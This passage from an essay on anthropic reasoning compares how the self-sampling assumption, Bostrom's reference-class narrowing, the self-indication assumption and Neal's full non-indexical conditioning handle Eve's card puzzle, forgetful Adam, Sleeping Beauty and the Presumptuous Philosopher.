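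In *Agencies, Capacities, and Anthropic Self-Selection* (2004), Ćirković takes a different approach, which Adelstein calls more promising and subtle. He argues that we should expect a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather to fail somehow, because otherwise he wouldn't be around to try. Similarly, people in the Adam and Eve stories should expect something to prevent the strange situation from arising. In Serpent's Advice, Adam should expect that he won't have sex. In Lazy Adam, he should expect to have few offspring even if no deer appears.

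For the card, this would mean that Eve should expect her plan to fall through. That follows only if the chance that the couple would stay childless after the wrong card is above about 2%. SSA then makes that failure a more likely explanation of Eve's early birth rank than the queen, while below 2% the queen is more likely.

One of Adelstein's several answers to this defence is a case in which a chance event is the most likely thing to keep the future population small. A nuclear device will destroy the world if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. The world is otherwise safe and likely to have a great many people. On Ćirković's approach, we should expect a 47. For instance, if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that something else would end the world early, and the future would otherwise be vast, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of a 47.

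He also argues that the stories are conceivable, which is enough to test a rule about credences. The people in them might live in a world with very simple physics, or have received a powerful revelation. If they were wrong about their situation, perhaps because some being had deceived them, we could still ask what they should believe given what they think they know. And even if nobody could ever be justified in such certainty, we can still say how a person who is certain should bet.

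Finally, Adelstein finds the proposed alternative strange too. Under it, Adam and Eve firmly intend to have a child but expect not to have one because they would have so many descendants. If it is odd for Eve's credence about a card to depend on how many people would come after her, it is about as odd for her predictions about her own behavior to depend on that.

Ćirković returned to the subject in *A Deflationary View of Capacities and Anthropic Thinking* (2025). According to the abstract in PhilPeople's *Milan Cirkovic*, most of these paradoxes come from unwarranted assumptions about the anomalous capacities of the people in them, not from anthropic reasoning itself. This diagnosis fits the case of an all-powerful world government better than Eve's. Eve needs extraordinary knowledge, but she only has to make up her mind and, if necessary, have a child.

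*Does the Self-Sampling Assumption Imply Clairvoyance?*, a forum post, describes a case that needs much less. You enter a laboratory without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. If it is Monday, the experimenter tells you so and tosses a fair coin in front of you. If the coin lands heads, you go home. If it lands tails, you take a drug that erases your memory of the visit and come back on Tuesday.

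The post treats the possible visits the way SSA treats observers. When you walk in, the probability is 1/2 that it is Monday and the coin will land heads, 1/4 that it is Monday and the coin will land tails, and 1/4 that it is Tuesday. Once you learn that it is Monday, the probability of heads rises to 2/3, although nobody has tossed the coin yet. Apart from the drug, an ordinary laboratory could run this experiment. But the experiment involves only one person, so someone who applies SSA to whole people, and not to their separate visits, can keep the probability of heads at 1/2.

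## Which rules give Eve ordinary odds, and what do they cost?

In Eve's calculation, the factor 2/N makes every card other than the queen look unlikely. A rule can restore ordinary odds by removing that factor or by cancelling it. Bostrom removes it by taking Eve's descendants out of her reference class. Supporters of the self-indication assumption (SIA) cancel it by giving more weight from the start to worlds with more people.

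### Bostrom's remedy: moments in place of people

In his 2001 article, Bostrom left open whether a different reference class could work. He develops a proposal in *Observation Selection Theory*, chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias*. It starts from the fact that you can be unsure what time it is as well as who you are. An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one observer's existence. Under the strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA), you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

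Bostrom's first example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. Under SSSA, he should always have a credence of 2/3 that he is in Room 1. SSA alone does not give him a credence for either room, because there is only one person he could be.

Bostrom calls the general rule the Observation Equation. It gives each possible moment that fits your evidence a weight equal to the probability of its world divided by the number of moments in that world that belong to your reference class. Your credence in a hypothesis is its share of the total weight.

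Bostrom applies this to a third version of Incubator. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails it creates one person, who has a black beard. On heads it also creates a second person, who has a white beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark, then an hour in the light with a mirror. If each person has one moment per hour, there are two moments on tails and four on heads.

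Suppose the lights come on and you see a black beard. If all the moments share one reference class, the chance that yours is a moment of seeing a black beard is 1/2 on tails and 1/4 on heads, so your credence in heads is 1/3. Eve's reasoning has the same form, since heads loses credence only because it adds another person. If your reference class instead contains only moments of seeing a black beard, every moment in it matches yours however the coin landed, and your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

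This seems to conflict with what you thought in the dark. You were certain to have a black beard if the coin landed tails and had an even chance of one if it landed heads, so your credence in heads, given a black beard, was 1/3. That suggests you should adopt 1/3 when you see the beard. Bostrom answers that you have lost information as well as gained it. You can no longer truthfully think "this moment does not know its beard colour", and "this moment" now refers to a different moment. Your new evidence is therefore not just your old evidence plus a black beard, so you need not keep your old conditional credences. He claims only that this makes separate reference classes permissible.

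Eve can use the same freedom. Suppose her reference class contains only moments at which one of the first couple is waiting to see the card. There is a reason to exclude her descendants' moments, since anyone who comes later can work out that the queen was not on top. Every moment in Eve's class then belongs to the first couple, whichever card is on top, so the factor 2/N becomes 1. The odds for the queen are 1 to 51, and Eve's credence is 1/52.

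### How narrow can the class be?

If Eve may shrink her class this far, she might as well include only moments she cannot tell apart from her own. Bostrom rejects this narrowest class because it would make much of cosmology impossible. Suppose that on one theory of a vast universe, nearly all observers measure the radiation left over from the early universe at 2.7 kelvin, and a few misled ones measure 3.1. A rival theory reverses the proportions. Our reading of 2.7 ought to favour the first theory. But with the narrowest class, both theories give our reading a probability of 1, because both imply that somebody gets it and the class includes only moments with that reading.

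He makes the same point with three rooms, each holding one person. Under the first theory, two of the people have black beards and one has a white beard. Under the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. If the theories start out equally likely and you have a black beard, your credence in the first should be 2/3. Using the narrowest reference class leaves it at 1/2.

Bostrom therefore needs a reference class wide enough to support scientific inference but narrow enough to give Eve ordinary odds, and his own treatment of Incubator shows how hard that is. In a variant where the machine creates a thousand people either way, all of them have black beards on tails, while on heads one has a black beard and 999 have white ones. Seeing a black beard should favour tails by 1,000 to 1, but the class that gave the welcome answer in the original version still gives 1/2. To get both the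 welcome answer and this one, you would have to separate black-bearded from white-bearded people when the size of the population depends on the coin, and put them together when it doesn't. What people know cannot justify this switch, because a white-bearded person can be sure of heads in both versions, much as Eve's descendants can be sure about the card.

In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021), JesseClifton considers the narrowest class worth accepting despite its odd verdict in equal-population cases. Carlsmith counts the indeterminacy of reference classes, and the "epicycles" people add to them, among the main reasons to give up SSA. He objects that nothing in the world makes one class the right one, so people can redraw it until they get the credence they wanted.

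Bostrom expects the choice of reference class to remain partly subjective, and compares it to the choice of prior credences, on which reasonable people can also differ. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison. He argues that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a choice of reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who counts as one of us, and that such a judgement should not change what Eve believes about a playing card.

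### Forgetful Adam

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* uses a thought experiment to challenge attempts to give Eve ordinary odds by narrowing the reference class. Adam is alone and doesn't know who he is, what year it is or whether he is the first human. He assigns 50% credence to the first human having enough descendants to bring the total to 10 billion people, and 50% to the first human having none. If there are no descendants, he must be the first human. If there are 10 billion people, he is very unlikely to be. Then a voice from the heavens tells him that he is Adam, the first human.

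It seems that Adam must now be almost certain that he will have no descendants. Suppose he also learns that, unless twenty fair coins all land heads, God will make him a wife and they will have billions of descendants. The ordinary chance of twenty heads is about one in a million. If the coins alone decide whether there will be one person or 10 billion, the odds in favour of twenty heads become about 9,500 to 1. Adelstein takes this to show that changing the reference class ignores the evidence without removing it. He also finds it parochial to exclude future people from the class, however similar they are to Adam.

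Bostrom could reply, as he does for Incubator, that after the voice speaks, Adam no longer knows that "this moment does not know its birth rank", so Adam may change his reference class and keep his credence at 50%.

Adelstein objects that someone who stays at 50% breaks a basic rule of probability, which is that you should not expect evidence to move your credence in a particular direction. Before the voice speaks, Adam thinks there is about an even chance he will hear that he is first. If he hears that, he stays at 50% for a large population. If he hears that he is not first, he becomes certain that the population is large. On average he will end up at about 75%, although he is at 50% now. Adelstein calls this the probabilistic version of "heads I win, tails we're even". He allows exceptions where you would only be around to see one of the outcomes, as when you expect to be more confident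 tomorrow that you survived today, but Adam will hear the answer either way.

Bostrom can say that the rule applies only to people who gain information without losing any. That is a weak defence of forgetful Adam, because all learning involves the kind of loss Bostrom describes. If you draw a ball from an urn and see that it is red, you can no longer think "this moment does not know the colour", but nobody thinks you can therefore ignore the colour. Bostrom needs to explain why the loss matters for Adam and not for someone who draws a ball, and his main reason is that the consequences are otherwise hard to accept.

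His case is stronger for Eve herself, who has always known her position and so has no earlier credence to depart from. Adelstein must also assume that she should believe what she would have believed if she had started out ignorant of her position and then learned it. Bostrom himself relied on a similar assumption when he first argued for SSA.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, offers a way to stop the argument earlier. She holds that rationality does not require any particular credence about who or where you are, beyond your credences about what the world is like. If so, Adam need not think that he would probably be a later person if there were 10 billion people. Eve need not use the factor 2/N either, so this view defends her ordinary odds by dropping the requirement that she reason as if she were a random sample.

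### Cancelling the factor with SIA

SIA weights each world by its number of observers, so the queen's side of Eve's odds gains a factor of 2 and the other side a factor of N. The odds for the queen are

(2 × 1) : (51 × N × 2/N) = 2 : 102 = 1 : 51.

Under SIA, Eve's credence in the queen is 1/52 whatever the value of N. With 2 billion people at stake, SIA first makes the other cards a billion times more likely relative to the queen, and Eve's early birth rank then makes them a billion times less likely. Forgetful Adam also gets a sensible answer. He starts out favouring the large population by 10 billion to 1, then returns to even odds when the voice tells him he is first. Because he still updates on that information, he breaks no rule of probability.

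To explain why existing should count as evidence for a large population, Olum uses another version of his numbered rooms. A fair coin decides whether the experimenter draws ten people or a thousand from a very large pool. Finding that she has drawn you should make you 99% sure that she drew a thousand, and then learning that your room is one of the first ten should bring you back to 50%.

A supporter of SSA will say that you were never in a pool, and will treat you like a subject the experimenter was bound to include. Olum replies that the experimenter cannot have been bound to include everyone. If she draws a thousand people, at most ten of them are people she would have included whichever way the coin fell, and you cannot infer from your existence that you are one of those ten.

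Adelstein asks us to imagine a googolplex of eggs, of which either all or only a few million hatch into people. Someone who finds that their own egg has hatched has excellent evidence that they all did. He thinks the same would be true if people didn't exist in eggs beforehand. A critic can doubt that, because an egg could have failed to hatch, but without one it is less clear what could have failed to become you.

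### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is a story of Bostrom's, which he and Ćirković use against Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates they find equally plausible. One implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the more populous theory is already a trillion times more likely.

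Bostrom and Ćirković call this "something close to a reductio". Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories really are equally likely beforehand. But he suggests that the larger the universe a theory proposes, the less initial credence it may deserve. People already treat promises this way. If a stranger offers to repay your dollar with ten million dollars tomorrow, you find the offer much less believable than a promise of ten dollars.

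Bostrom and Ćirković answer with a second story, in which the two theories agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the denser theory and loses. The experiment that settled the bet had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the wrong result, so his odds for the denser theory drop from a trillion to one to a million to one, and he gladly bets on it again.

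Adelstein and Carlsmith both point out that nobody should be certain of SIA. A philosopher who loses such a bet has reason to doubt SIA as well as the experiment. This makes his behaviour less foolish, but it does not justify the trillion-to-one odds.

Adelstein also argues that SSA makes people presumptuous in the other direction. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, a philosopher who accepts SSA could tell them that their data must be wrong, since otherwise we would be surprisingly late in human history. This is a good reply to a defender of SSA with a wide reference class. It is weaker against Bostrom's flexible version, which can exclude the prehistoric humans but then has the drawback already described.

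Carlsmith thinks the philosopher's conclusion may be a "good bullet", an unpleasant result worth accepting because every way of avoiding it is worse. He argues that it follows from a view many people already hold about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. On this view, she should give heads a credence of 1/3 on waking, because tails brings two awakenings and heads only one. By the same reasoning, if tails brought a trillion awakenings, she should favor tails by a trillion to one. The philosopher applies this reasoning to the number of observers instead of the number of awakenings.

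Neal supports 1/3 by adding a Prince whom the experimenters wake on both days however the coin lands. When the Prince finds Beauty awake beside him, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, since she had a 1/2 chance of being awake if the coin landed heads and was certain to be awake if it landed tails. Beauty has the same information, so if she stays at 1/2 because her reference class contains only her own awakenings, they will disagree about the coin despite agreeing on all the facts. This is another reason to distrust narrow reference classes.

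SIA has more trouble with infinite populations. Carlsmith concedes that it implies we should be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, and then gives no clear guidance about which infinite universe we are in. Adelstein accepts a stronger conclusion, that every possible person exists, and notes that some philosophers believe this for other reasons. Anyone who finds it incredible that Eve can know a card from her birth rank may find it at least as incredible that she can know from her own existence that every possible person exists.

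### Does SIA allow a trick of its own?

SIA also has a reversed version of the card trick. Suppose a machine shuffles a deck and creates 2 billion people if the queen is on top and two people if it isn't, and nobody knows their place in the order. Under SIA, each person should favour the queen by about 20 million to 1, the same odds Eve reaches under SSA.

Adelstein accepts results like this because the card is in the past and the people it produced are present evidence of what happened, just as there is present evidence about Alexander the Great. He insists that SIA never makes a future event likely merely because it would create many people. People who already exist know that they came before the event, so the weights cancel.

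Copies of yourself are a harder case for this defence, since they might not know that they came later. In a version of Save the puppy made for SIA, you build a machine that will create a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room, if and only if the boulder swerves. You then walk into a sealed white room yourself. Before you go in, you know that you are the original, so you should give a swerve its ordinary chance of one in a million. Once you are inside and could be any of the copies, SIA puts the odds at about a million to one in favour of the boulder having swerved.

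So you can predict that you will soon be confident of something you now think is almost impossible. In all but one case in a million, there will be no copies, and you will come out to find a dead puppy. This is odd, but it differs importantly from Eve's case. Under SSA, you expect the plan to work before you carry it out, so you have reason to look for such a button. Under SIA, you expect it to fail, and you become optimistic only after you lose track of which person you are.

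Carlsmith grants that, under SIA, you can later want to depart from the plan you would choose in advance. He notes that many other views have this problem, and suggests that anyone troubled by it adopt an "updateless" decision theory, under which people follow the policy they would have chosen at the start.

### Ordinary odds without a reference class

Neal gets Eve's ordinary odds from a rule he calls full non-indexical conditioning. You take into account everything you know, down to your most trivial memories, but only as the fact that somebody has those memories, not that you are that person. When Neal applies the rule to the Doomsday argument, the chance that the person with your birth rank has exactly your memories does not depend on how many people come later, so you learn nothing about their number from your birth rank. Likewise, there is a first woman with some set of memories whichever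 card is on top, so the probability of the queen stays at 1/52. The rule needs no reference class, but where people do not know their place it usually gives the same answers as SIA, because a larger population has more chances to contain someone with your memories. It therefore also faces the Presumptuous Philosopher objection. Neal thinks the philosopher may well be right when the theories differ in how densely observers fill the universe, and that the story supports no clear conclusion when they differ in the size of the universe.

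Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, find this consequence of Neal's rule unacceptable. They calculate that under the rule, with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, a woman who knows only that she exists should be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. To avoid this, they multiply the probability that someone with her memories exists by the probability that a random draw from all observers would pick her. This removes the philosopher's confidence but brings back the Doomsday argument's factor of 1/N, which gives Eve odds of 20 million to 1 again.

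Brewer and colleagues would not let Eve get ordinary odds by narrowing her reference class, because they think the class must be at least as large as the population she is asking about. Like Bostrom, they deny that the mistakes of people in unusual positions refute the rule, even when the last survivor of a catastrophe wrongly concludes that few people ever lived.
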